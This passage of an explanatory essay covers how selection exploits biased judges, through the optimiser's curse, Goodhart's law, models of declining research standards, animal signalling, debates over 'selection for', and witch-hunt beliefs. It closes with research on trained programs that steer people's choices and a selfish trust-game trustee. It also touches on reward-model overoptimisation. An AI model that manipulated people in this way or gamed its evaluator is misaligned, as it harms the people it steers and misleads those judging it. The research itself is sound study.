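and likewise for b. The average score rises by 2.665 × 1.612 ≈ 4.30. Appeal to the bias rises by 2.665 × 2.8 / 1.612 ≈ 4.63, while true value falls by about 0.33. The judge sees a large improvement and gets items that are worse than a random draw from the original population. If fresh variation restored the same spread and correlation after every round, ten rounds would raise the score by 43 and lower the true value by 3.3.

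True value falls whenever Cov(v, s) is negative, so the condition for harm is:

Var(v) + Cov(v, b) < 0

Equivalently, the correlation between v and b must be below −σ_v/σ_b, where σ_v and σ_b are their standard deviations. In this example the threshold is −0.5. A correlation can't be below −1, so harm in this sense also requires items to vary more in their appeal to the bias than in their true value.

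With zero correlation, Cov(v, s) is simply Var(v), which is positive, so true value rises:

| | Change in score | Change in b | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge, correlation −0.6 | +4.30 | +4.63 | −0.33 |
| Biased judge, correlation 0 | +5.96 | +4.77 | +1.19 |
| Judge who scores v alone | +2.67 | not scored | +2.67 |

The judge in the middle row still loses out, because it gains 1.19 where an accurate judge would have gained 2.67. A biased agent can therefore miss much of the possible gain while everything it selects keeps getting better, and it may have no reason to suspect anything.

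### Random error and the optimiser's curse

Random errors also mislead a judge, but selection cannot build on them as it can on a bias. Suppose a judge scores 100 worthless options, each with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, so anyone who takes it at face value will overestimate that option.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this disappointment comes from selection, since each estimate on its own is unbiased. With three equally good options, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers unequal options. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option but is worth no more, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best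 option's, which averages zero.

The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the judge picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Picking the top option is still sensible when the errors are random. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the decision may be good even if the estimate of its value is too optimistic. In the first row of the table above, by contrast, the decision is bad, and the judge would do better to pick at random.

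The two kinds of error also differ in what the copies inherit. If someone made 100 copies of the winning worthless option and the judge scored them afresh, their average score would be about zero, because the winner's high score came from random error in a single judgment. In the Price equation, the second term cancels the first. But when an item appeals to a systematic bias, it does so through its own features, so copies with those features score highly again. Selection can therefore accumulate features that fit a systematic bias, which it can't do with random error.

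Selection also cannot exploit a systematic error that affects every option equally. A judge who overrates everything by 5 points ranks the options in the same order as an accurate judge would. Variants must differ in how strongly they trigger a bias before selection can favour the ones that trigger it most.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme scores towards that expectation. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is harder to answer for a biased judge. In the example with a correlation of −0.6, the best estimate of an item's true value is −0.077 times its score, so a judge who understood this would prefer *low* scores. But the judge would first have to know how an item's appeal to its own bias varies with the item's true value.

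### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The optimiser's curse is closest to the regressional kind, in which the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players who are worse than their height suggested. In the extremal kind, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds, a problem that may not have appeared under weaker selection.

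The other two kinds are causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind with answers to questions. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, an agent manipulates the proxy. Selection for appeal to a bias can produce much the same result without such an agent, because the features that persist are the ones that raise the score.

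In the judge example, the score is a poor measure of true value even before selection, with a correlation of −0.12. A small change makes the example a case of Goodhart's law. Suppose the standard deviation of b is only 0.5 at first, perhaps because nobody has yet had a reason to make items that appeal to the bias. If the correlation between v and b is still −0.6, the score has a correlation of 0.87 with true value, so the judge can reasonably rely on it. Once the score determines what gets copied, variants that appeal much more to the bias can spread. If the standard deviation of b reaches 2, the correlation between score and true value falls to −0.12. It falls because the items now vary more in how much they appeal to the judge's bias, which has not changed.

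How often extreme errors occur also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G. This has the same form as s = v + b. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are comparatively common, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

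In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the usual assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the discrepancy and the goal both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are rare. This is compatible with the judge example, in which average true value changes along a straight line as the score rises, so selecting harder takes the judge further in the same direction. They also give an example of overoptimisation with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, in which pushing the measure further eventually damages the goal.

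### Research methods that nobody chose

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled selection by institutions that want good research but reward publications. Their model contains 100 labs, which test hypotheses of which 10 per cent are true. Each lab has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort level, e, between 1 and 100. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is:

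α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

Effort reduces false positives but takes time, so a lab with effort e starts a study in each time step with probability h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Labs always publish positive results on new hypotheses and never publish negative ones. At the end of each step an old lab closes. The lab with the highest accumulated payoff in a random sample of ten then founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath averaged the results of 50 runs of a million steps each.

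The labs started with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. When effort could evolve, it collapsed, and false discoveries came to dominate the literature. Under the formulas, the pressure towards low effort is strong. A lab at the starting level publishes a new finding in about 8 per cent of time steps, and 36 per cent of its findings are false. A lab with the minimum effort, whose false-positive rate is 67 per cent, publishes in 68 per cent of time steps, nearly nine times as often, and 88 per cent of its findings are false.

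Careless methods spread in the model because they produce more papers and the selecting institutions count true and false papers alike. No lab cheats or adjusts its methods in response to incentives.

Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication would prevent the decline. They made every replication publishable and penalized a lab 100 times the value of a new finding when its work failed to replicate. Effort still fell, even when half of all studies were replications. With frequent replication, careful labs could do better on average, but some careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest payoffs. In the model, top performers leave most of the descendants.

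As evidence that something similar happens in real science, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 per cent, and it did not increase over the period, despite decades of published advice to use larger samples. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, since other causes could also keep power low. In a separate model by Higginson and Munafò, summarised in *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, research groups do best for themselves by running small studies with only 10 to 40 per cent power.

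Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a mistake in the original code, which had ignored each lab's own replication rate. In the corrected version, labs turn to careless replications until nearly all studies are replications, after about 730,000 steps. Careless new research then takes over again. Effort still collapses. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction that keeps their conclusions.

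Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, made a more serious objection. In the original model, effort improves only how well labs test hypotheses, but labs can also use effort to choose better hypotheses, for example by developing theory. When Stewart and Plotkin let effort raise the share of true hypotheses from 1 per cent towards 25 per cent, high effort became stable and false positives stayed near the technical minimum. A lab that reduced its effort would pick more false hypotheses and then reject most of them, so it would publish less. When the share was 25 per cent for every lab regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before.

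Selection works the same way in their result, but the covariance between care and publication changes sign. If careful labs publish more, selection for publications favours care. Even then, a field in their model can still end up careless, depending partly on where it starts. Both models also treat science as the testing of hypotheses that are simply true or false, which *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* describes as limiting. The simulations therefore show that selection can degrade research without anyone intending it, but not how far it has done so in any actual field.

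### Where the mechanism breaks

Selection cannot exploit a bias if no suitable variant arises, as in the relative of the túngara frog whose females prefer chucks that their own males never make. Enquist and colleagues tested the effect of the supply of variants by simulating their breeding game, in which a female's optimal effort is 0.5. Male appearance could mutate, and so could the female's separate response to each appearance. Female effort stayed at the optimum when only one appearance was possible. With two or more, there was no stable outcome, and in most simulations males evolved appearances that induced too much effort. Males obtained more effort as the number of possible appearances increased.

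The mechanism also fails if the judge's response doesn't affect what gets copied. Breweries do not make more of the bottles that male beetles prefer. Enquist and his colleagues observe that transport authorities put up plainer road signs than shops and restaurants do. They attribute this to the greater conflict of interest between businesses and their customers, but feedback probably contributes too, because a restaurant may close if its sign attracts nobody, while a speed-limit sign stays up whether or not drivers like it.

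Finally, the judge may learn to resist, or its descendants may evolve resistance. In the simulations, selection reduced the females' response to any appearance that males were currently benefiting from. But it could not affect responses to appearances that no male had, so those responses drifted at random, and some became excessive. When a mutation gave a male an appearance that triggered one of these excessive responses, he had an immediate advantage. The most common appearance changed roughly once every 70 to 250 generations, but some degree of manipulation persisted.

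Another simulation gave the females a small neural network instead of a list of separate responses, so that they generalised from familiar appearances to new ones. Manipulation decreased but did not disappear. After 150,000 generations, Enquist and his colleagues stopped evolution in one sex. Males evolving alone became better at manipulating, while the effort of females evolving alone reached the optimum. Rice found a similar pattern in a 1996 experiment on fruit flies. He let only the males evolve, and after 30 to 40 generations they were better at obtaining matings, while females exposed to them died at higher rates.

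Enquist and his colleagues argue that no judge, however intelligent, could store a separate correct response to everything it might encounter, since even 1,000 sensory receptors that are each either on or off allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. It has to generalise, which sometimes leads to mistakes in new situations. Better senses don't necessarily protect an animal, because they let it perceive more things that might mislead it. In their simulations, females with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate.

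These are simple simulations, and many biologists think that signals between members of a species are usually closer to a stable balance in which receivers respond sensibly. It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a particular signal. Before each breeding attempt, the male black wheatear, a bird weighing about 40 grams, carries one to two kilograms of stones while his mate watches. This may be a reliable sign of his quality that she benefits from responding to, or an exaggerated form of nest building that gets her to breed earlier or more often than is good for her. Enquist and his colleagues favour manipulation as a general explanation, but they concede that the best level of response is difficult to measure within a species, so their evidence for how common manipulation is remains weaker than their argument that it can last.

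Human culture produces new variants much faster than human genes can respond, so resistance has to come mostly from learning. Psychology after 2012 is an encouraging example. After widely reported failures to replicate earlier findings, researchers began to demand larger samples and stricter methods. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* reports that the median sample in six journals rose from 40 in 1995 to 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024 and found that results had become statistically stronger in every branch of the field.

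The journals that judge research changed along with the research itself. In a summary of his study, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* (Association for Psychological Science), Bogdan reports that leading journals used to publish less robust results than average and now publish more robust ones. The change in incentives is incomplete, because researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to publish the weakest results. He attributes about two-thirds of that pattern to their preference for expensive and subtle topics, which would leave about a third unexplained by choice of topic.

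## Who or what does the exploiting

Careless methods spread through Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs because institutions reward long lists of publications, but it isn't obvious who or what has exploited the institutions. It could be the competition that filtered the labs, the careless methods that came out of it, or a person who arranged the competition for their own ends. It may also be that nobody exploited anybody, and "exploit" is only a vivid word for a chain of causes.

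When a mousetrap baited with cheese catches a mouse, the exploiter is the person who set the trap, because that person knew of the mouse's poor judgement and used it. Nobody exploited the jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles. The cuckoo and the orchid are harder cases, because they gain from a mistake that no one planned to use. The exploiter there could be the process of selection or the organism it produced, or there may be no exploiter.

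### Organisms as agents, and selection as an agent

Biologists often talk about evolved things as though they had goals and strategies, which Godfrey-Smith calls agential thinking. According to Wilson's review, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two types in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Type 1 treats a product of selection, usually an organism, as the agent. A biologist might say a cactus aims to survive and its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say Mother Nature picks the best traits and throws out the worst. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified, while type 2 tends to cause confusion.

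His main reason for trusting type 1 is what he calls unity of purpose. It makes sense to describe an organism as having goals when its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness, and so complement one another. For example, a cuckoo chick evicts the host's eggs and makes a begging call, both of which help it get more food. Describing the chick as trying to monopolise the food therefore summarises its behaviour correctly and suggests to a biologist what else to look for.

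Unity of purpose can fail inside a single organism. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes get into the next generation. Okasha says that we can think of the sterility as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. He is still cautious about treating genes as agents, because they show neither goal-directed behaviour nor flexible responses to their surroundings. His only reason for doing so is that they can have adaptations.

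Natural selection is a worse candidate. Okasha examines several mathematical attempts to show that it maximises fitness and finds no theoretical justification for the general claim, because the models rely on restrictive assumptions. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 thinking has too often led people to see selection as goal-directed, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended this type of thinking.

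Exploitation provides another reason to avoid type 2, which treats selection as an agent. Selection shaped the cuckoo's begging call, but it also shaped the ability of some hosts to recognise and reject a cuckoo's egg. If selection were an agent, it would be helping both sides and gaining nothing from either. The cuckoo is on only one side, and it gains food by exploiting the host.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree, even in people, so we cannot use it to decide which things count as agents. In the red fire ant, workers with one genetic makeup kill queens with another, apparently recognising them by smell. We can describe this as a gene eliminating its rival or as ants killing queens, and Wilson sees nothing in the facts that forces us to treat the gene as the agent instead of the ants. For most claims about exploitation, the choice between organism and gene makes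 little difference, because the same lineage gains from the same wasps whether we name the orchid or the genes behind its scent.

The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) thinks such worries miss the point of agential talk. He argues that people are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and that logical problems which stump most people become easy in that form. So biologists who think this way are more likely to notice important effects than if they thought only about changing gene frequencies. This is a good defence of agential thinking as a way to find hypotheses, but the hypotheses it produces can be false. Whether an orchid exploits wasps still depends on how it came to have its scent.

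### The argument that selection cannot choose between properties

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot support claims of this kind. Fodor had introduced the problem in a 2007 essay for the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don’t Have Wings*. The domes of St Mark's in Venice rest on arches, and arches of this kind always leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. An architect had the domes in mind, so we can say that the arches are there to hold them up and the spandrels are a by-product. If cathedrals grew wild, Fodor asks, what would make that explanation right, rather than one in which the arches exist for the sake of the spandrels? He sees the same difficulty with polar bears, which might owe their success to being white or to matching their surroundings.

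Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs the book's argument. Let T and T* be two properties that always occur together in a population:

1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would otherwise have happened must be true. For example, if T and T* had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with something in mind, or if there are laws about which properties selection favours.
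3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps its bearer depends so heavily on circumstances.
5. Therefore it is false that there was selection for T but not for T*.

Let T be "fits the male wasp's bias" and T* be "contains this mixture of chemicals". Every flower with one property has the other. If the argument is sound, it is never true that selection favoured a scent for exploiting the bias, so the history condition for exploitation never holds in the wild. Only human designers could then be exploiters, since they can have a victim's weakness in mind.

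Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make this contrast with breeders. People who bred animals for wool or milk also got curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats. We know these other traits were incidental because we can ask the breeders what they wanted, or make an educated guess, but in the wild there is nobody to ask.

Even when someone does the choosing, their intentions don't settle why some things get chosen over others. Suppose an editor sincerely says that she picks articles for their accuracy, but she actually responds to a confident tone. Over the years, her magazine fills up with confident articles. If we asked her why those articles succeeded, she would give the wrong answer. Her contributors, or their writing habits, could be exploiting her bias.

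### Sober's reply

Elliott Sober answers that "selection for" describes a cause. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it reproduce more successfully on average, whatever the reason. When hearts spread, there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only, because pumping helped organisms reproduce and thumping did not.

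He illustrates the difference with a toy. Horizontal disks divide a container into levels, and the holes in the disks get smaller from top to bottom. The container holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When a child shakes it, the green balls drop to the bottom while the others get stuck above. The green balls reach the bottom because they are small, not because they are green. A large green ball would have stayed at the top. Although the toy has no mind, it has selected for size and not for colour.

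Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that what a sieve selects for depends on the user. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that people can choose whether success means reaching the bottom or staying at the top. Either way, size rather than colour explains the result. Nobody has to make that choice in natural selection, because success is survival and reproduction.

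The premise about laws is also weak. The gravitational pull on the Earth depends on the position and mass of everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. Sober's biological example is R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. That generalisation covers cases that never happened, and it includes the relevant circumstances. Fodor had conceded in an earlier exchange that a sorting toy's structure was enough to settle what it selected for. Sober (2008), in *Fodor’s Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asked why the same could not be true of mechanisms in nature.

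The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher reached a similar verdict in the *Boston Review*. Sober reports that they, like several other reviewers, took the argument to imply that no science could separate causes from correlations. They concluded that the book's discussions "rest on mistakes and confusions", as quoted in *Two philosophers review What Darwin Got Wrong* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010).

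Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that this misreads them. In their reply to critics, they call it preposterous to deny that one of two correlated traits may be the real cause of success, or that scientists can find out which. They claim only that the theory of natural selection cannot distinguish the cause from the correlated trait. This concession seems to leave little of their objection. If pumping blood causes survival and thumping does not, then there has been selection for pumping, and no further fact is needed. We don't need the theory to identify the cause in every species in advance, just as we don't need a theory of disease to identify what killed a particular patient.

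Lewontin was one of the less hostile reviewers. In The New York Review of Books, he stressed how misleading the metaphor of "selection" can be, because Darwin took it from breeders, who choose consciously. The philosopher of biology Mohan Matthen, quoted in Leiter Reports' *Dupre on “What Darwin Got Wrong” Got Wrong* (2010), thought Lewontin's review was perhaps the most sympathetic response from anyone competent in the field.

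### What survives of the objection

A correlation between a feature and success does not show that the feature exploits anything. Cuckoo chicks have both a red mouth and a rapid call, and researchers had to test each separately to show that hosts respond only to the call. Fodor himself illustrates this method with whisky and ice: you can learn which one makes you tipsy by having each without the other. Geneticists do the same when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together.

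Such experiments work only on living populations, so many claims about what a feature was selected for in the past will remain uncertain. That does not mean such claims are never true.

The orchid's scent raises a further problem, because nobody can separate its chemicals from its fit with the wasp's bias. But the test of better judgement still applies. Males that could tell the flower from a female wasp would not visit it, so the scent's success depends on their mistake. The claim that selection favoured a feature for exploiting a bias then literally means that the feature spread because of responses a more accurate judge would not have made.

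The test cannot pick out a single correct description. We can say that selection favoured releasing the chemicals, attracting males or fooling males, and each phrase names part of the same chain of causes. This matters to philosophers who want evolutionary history to determine what a mental state is about. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, examines their use of Sober's distinction for that purpose, a use that had already been seriously criticised. Rosenberg (2013) thinks Fodor has shown that Darwinian accounts of the mind and of evolution must be accepted or rejected together. Since he accepts the Darwinian account of evolution, he takes seriously the possibility that what our mental states are about is indeterminate.

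A claim of exploitation can be true despite this indeterminacy. It requires that the feature spread through the victim's error, which all three descriptions of the orchid allow. The indeterminacy is a problem only for the claim that the flower's signal to the wasp means "here is a female" and nothing else.

### Free-floating rationales

The philosopher Daniel Dennett speaks of reasons as well as causes. He uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a design even though nobody ever had it in mind. One of his favourite examples is the lancet fluke, a parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow the ant and become the fluke's next host. In *Comment on Boudry*, Dennett (2018) calls the fluke clueless but the rationale for its behaviour unmistakable.

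A rationale of this kind need not involve a bias. The fluke takes over the ant's behaviour much as rabies takes over a dog's, so an ant with better judgement would still climb the grass. The cuckoo's call works by making parents misjudge how much food the nest needs, so its rationale does involve a bias.

Critics say that Dennett's talk of rationales is only a manner of speaking. Fodor points out that there is no Mother Nature to have reasons. He allows that science probably needs metaphors, but insists that someone must be able to replace them with literal claims when pressed. That demand is fair, and Dennett can meet it. Giving the rationale of the cuckoo's call means saying which of its effects caused earlier cuckoos with similar calls to leave more descendants, and that is a causal claim that could be false.

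The literal version also shows where the word "reason" misleads. A person who cheats for a reason can stop when the reason no longer applies, or change methods before the victim notices. If an orchid's wasp died out, the flower would keep producing its scent, perhaps for many generations, because nothing in the plant represents what the scent is for. A free-floating rationale explains how a feature came about, but it supports predictions only as far as selection keeps working the same way.

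### Millikan's challenge

It is harder to identify an exploiter when the victims are humans rather than wasps. A cuckoo has its own way of reproducing, so its interests can conflict with those of the birds that feed it. But a belief or custom reproduces only when people adopt it and pass it on, usually for purposes of their own, so it seems that any purpose it has must come from them.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan made this point about memes, Richard Dawkins's name for cultural items that spread by copying. She accepted that the mental mechanisms people use to learn and copy sometimes misfire, but she saw no reason to suppose that the misfires systematically produce memes with purposes different from those of our genes or our minds. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) call this Millikan's challenge and say that talk of cultural parasites is empty unless someone can meet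 it.

They reject "panmemetics", which treats all of human culture as a collection of selfish agents. They also reject counting any custom as a parasite if it reduces people's biological fitness. That test is too permissive, since someone who gives up having children for a career may be doing exactly what they want.

Dennett answers Millikan by separating two kinds of purpose that she mentions together. Evolution has tuned animals to pursue goals that usually serve their genes, but when circumstances change, an animal may carefully and skilfully pursue a goal that doesn't. If a mind's purposes can differ from those of the genes that built it, he sees no reason why a meme's purposes can't differ from both, or why a meme can't evolve to do mindlessly what a fluke does.

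This shows that a conflict of purposes is possible, but not how selection could produce one from items that people copy on purpose. Boudry and Hofhuis explain how by focusing on systems of false belief. Someone who sincerely acts on a false belief for a good purpose can bring about the opposite. If the resulting damage also makes the belief more convincing or better known, the belief will spread through people's efforts to protect themselves. Boudry and Hofhuis give the witch persecutions of early modern Europe as an example.

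Neither they nor Dennett thinks that most culture works like this. Dennett grants that the memetic perspective is often nearly useless for modern culture, where people design much of what spreads. Physicists use E = mc² because it describes how energy relates to mass, but Dennett thinks that only the meme's own success explains why people with little idea what it means wear it on T-shirts.

### The witch persecutions

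Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for diabolical witchcraft. *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry 2019) describes the cluster of beliefs behind the killings, which first appeared in rough form in the western Alps. Witches were believed to make a pact with the Devil, who gave them the power to cause disease, kill livestock and destroy harvests. They were also believed to meet at secret gatherings called sabbats and to be able to fly to distant ones. Because the crime was considered so grave and so well hidden, courts could set aside the usual limits on torture.

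These beliefs combined to keep trials going. A hailstorm or a dead cow could now count as evidence of a crime. Torture produced confessions, and belief in the sabbat meant that anyone who confessed must have seen other witches there. Belief in flight meant that those witches might live in another town. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system was too well designed to be an accident.

The number of accomplices each suspect named could greatly change how many trials followed. Suppose, for illustration, that on average one accusation in twenty leads to a trial, and that no name comes up twice. If each suspect names 20 accomplices, each trial leads to one more, and the number of trials per round stays at one. If each suspect names 60, each trial leads to three more, and the fifth round after the first trial has 243. Before the Trier trials of around 1590, inquisitors had usually been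 content with up to 20 names, but one suspect in the Trier region named 60.

Harris concluded that the system must have served someone, and scholars have proposed many beneficiaries:

- Hugh Trevor-Roper saw witch-hunting as a tool of the Church, which later became a weapon between Catholics and Protestants.
- Harris thought that the rich had invented an enemy to distract the rebellious poor.
- Robert Muchembled described a campaign by city elites to discipline the countryside, and Anne Barstow described a means of keeping women in their place.
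- Historians who drew on anthropology suggested that communities relieved their tensions by attacking a common enemy.
- Others suspected that the persecutors wanted the property of the people they convicted.

According to Hofhuis and Boudry, most specialists no longer explain the witch hunts as a whole as a hidden plan that served the persecutors' interests. In the surviving documents, persecutors discuss the danger of witches and how to stop them, not how to subdue peasants or women. The pattern of accusations doesn't fit such a plan either, since about a quarter of the victims were men, women often made the accusations, and members of the elite accused one another. Trials were expensive, the property of the dead rarely went to the persecutors, and large hunts left communities more divided than before. Individual greed and family feuds played a part in particular trials, but they cannot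 account for the scale of the hunts.

Many historians have given up on general explanations of the witch hunts. Hofhuis and Boudry propose that selection gave beliefs about witches their design, without benefiting any person. Ideas about witches varied from place to place. Those that happened to set off large hunts attracted more attention, so they reached more people and influenced later trials, where new details arose.

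Trier is their main example. After years of bad weather, a boy's stories about a sabbat helped start a panic, and the courts burned hundreds of people, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. News sheets, chronicles and sermons carried reports across Germany. Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used book on how to prosecute witches. People elsewhere then came to expect large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof, and cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg held similar hunts.

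They contrast this with the province of Holland, where people who believed in sabbats at all pictured a modest dance nearby with a few witches, and persecutions seldom went beyond a few executions. In Germany, reports that dozens of witches had met near Wiesensteig led to 62 executions in 1562, which encouraged large hunts elsewhere.

Hofhuis and Boudry consider other evolutionary explanations. Cultural group selection would require communities that hunted witches to outcompete those that did not, but the hunts harmed the communities that held them, rarely recurred in the same place, and came and went too fast. Random drift can spread a harmful custom, but they doubt it could assemble a set of beliefs so well suited to producing trials.

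Some people also promoted witch-hunting deliberately. The friar Heinrich Kramer published his *Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches as he did. Yet he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, although the idea already existed, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Historians have suggested other reasons for the omission, such as the book's rigid scholastic form, but Hofhuis and Boudry think Kramer may not have realised how useful the sabbat would be. If so, even a committed promoter of witch-hunting overlooked the most effective part of the witchcraft belief.

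### Whether the persecutors' own motives are enough

The philosopher Mary Midgley used the same persecutions as an argument against memes. She granted that witch-hunting looks like an infection, but she thought calling it one explains nothing. To understand it, we have to examine what people feared and wanted. Her case has become stronger as historians have accepted that the persecutors were sincere. Judges interrogated suspects because they believed witches were killing people's cattle and children, and Binsfeld wrote his book because he thought other towns were in danger. Every step has a human motive, so the explanation doesn't seem to need a parasite.

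Hofhuis and Boudry agree that an explanation has to begin with those fears. But a motive explains what someone does with a belief, whereas they want to know why these beliefs became common in this form. A reed warbler's urge to feed its young explains why it feeds a cuckoo chick, but not why the chick calls so fast. Similarly, fear of witches explains why a judge who believed in huge sabbats would demand long lists of names, but not why belief in huge sabbats became more common than belief in small dances.

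Their explanation of that success is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the cuckoo's case. Holland and the lands around Trier differed in religion, politics and law as well as in their ideas about sabbats. Nobody has counted how many versions of the beliefs reached new places and failed to catch on. Hofhuis and Boudry describe a handful of cases in which a sensational hunt led to others, but so few cases could be picked to fit the explanation.

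Fodor's problem also arises here in practice. Stories of night flight and orgies accompanied large hunts, and either might explain why the beliefs spread. The hunts may have publicised the stories, as Hofhuis and Boudry think, or people may have repeated the stories because they were lurid. In the second case, the hunts were a side effect, and selection did not favour the beliefs for causing hunts. Historians could test this by looking at places where the stories circulated but courts refused to torture. If the stories spread and lasted just as well there, the hunts probably did not sustain them.

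If Hofhuis and Boudry are right, the witch persecutions meet the conditions for exploitation in the functional sense. The persecutors made systematic errors, reading misfortune as malice and treating confessions under torture as reliable. Beliefs that produced more of these errors gained more believers, while the believers lost neighbours and sometimes their own lives. The beliefs gained only by spreading, since a belief cannot enjoy anything. Hofhuis and Boudry say that witch beliefs have no literal interests, and that calling them selfish is a tool for understanding what happened.

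People did learn from the hunts, but often too late to help anyone else. Within a few decades, people in Trier were recording their anguish over the trials, and the city never again had a hunt on that scale. By then, Binsfeld's book and the news reports had reached places that had not been through such a hunt. Resistance eventually spread too, and from the 1630s persecutions tended to become milder. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to a disease that stops spreading because it harms its hosts so badly. The resemblance is loose, because much of the resistance came from people who read about the trials and argued against their procedures.

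Dennett praises the account for explaining a cleverly designed evil without villains. The design may have had no author, but that does not excuse the judges, who chose to torture people. They could have done as many other courts did and stopped at a few victims or never opened a case.

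## Learning algorithms that exploit human and machine judgement

The history condition is easier to check in experiments with learning algorithms than outside them, because researchers choose an algorithm's feedback and can compare its behaviour before and after training. Historians, by contrast, have to work out from scattered documents why some beliefs about witches spread and others died out. But people set up all of the experiments with algorithms, so it is harder to say how much of the exploitation was blind.

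### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs, which they called adversaries, to push people towards particular choices. They tested the adversaries in three tasks on volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

In the first task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary selects which squares will pay. Its goal is to make the person choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials, so it can't reward only the target. In training, the adversary's only feedback was a point each time a simulated person chose the target.

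The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square on 70 per cent of trials, though equal payouts might have suggested 50 per cent. In simulations, one of its tactics was to reward the target steadily until the simulated person settled there, then assign rewards to the other square, where the person never saw them. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

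The second task had 350 trials. People had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10 per cent of trials. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people in this test made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people were more likely to press by mistake. The effect is small, and the analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.

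The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and may send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple whatever the person sends, and the trustee chooses how much to return. The adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded one version for its own earnings and another for ending with the same earnings as the person. The selfish version started with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the selfish version or the random trustee.

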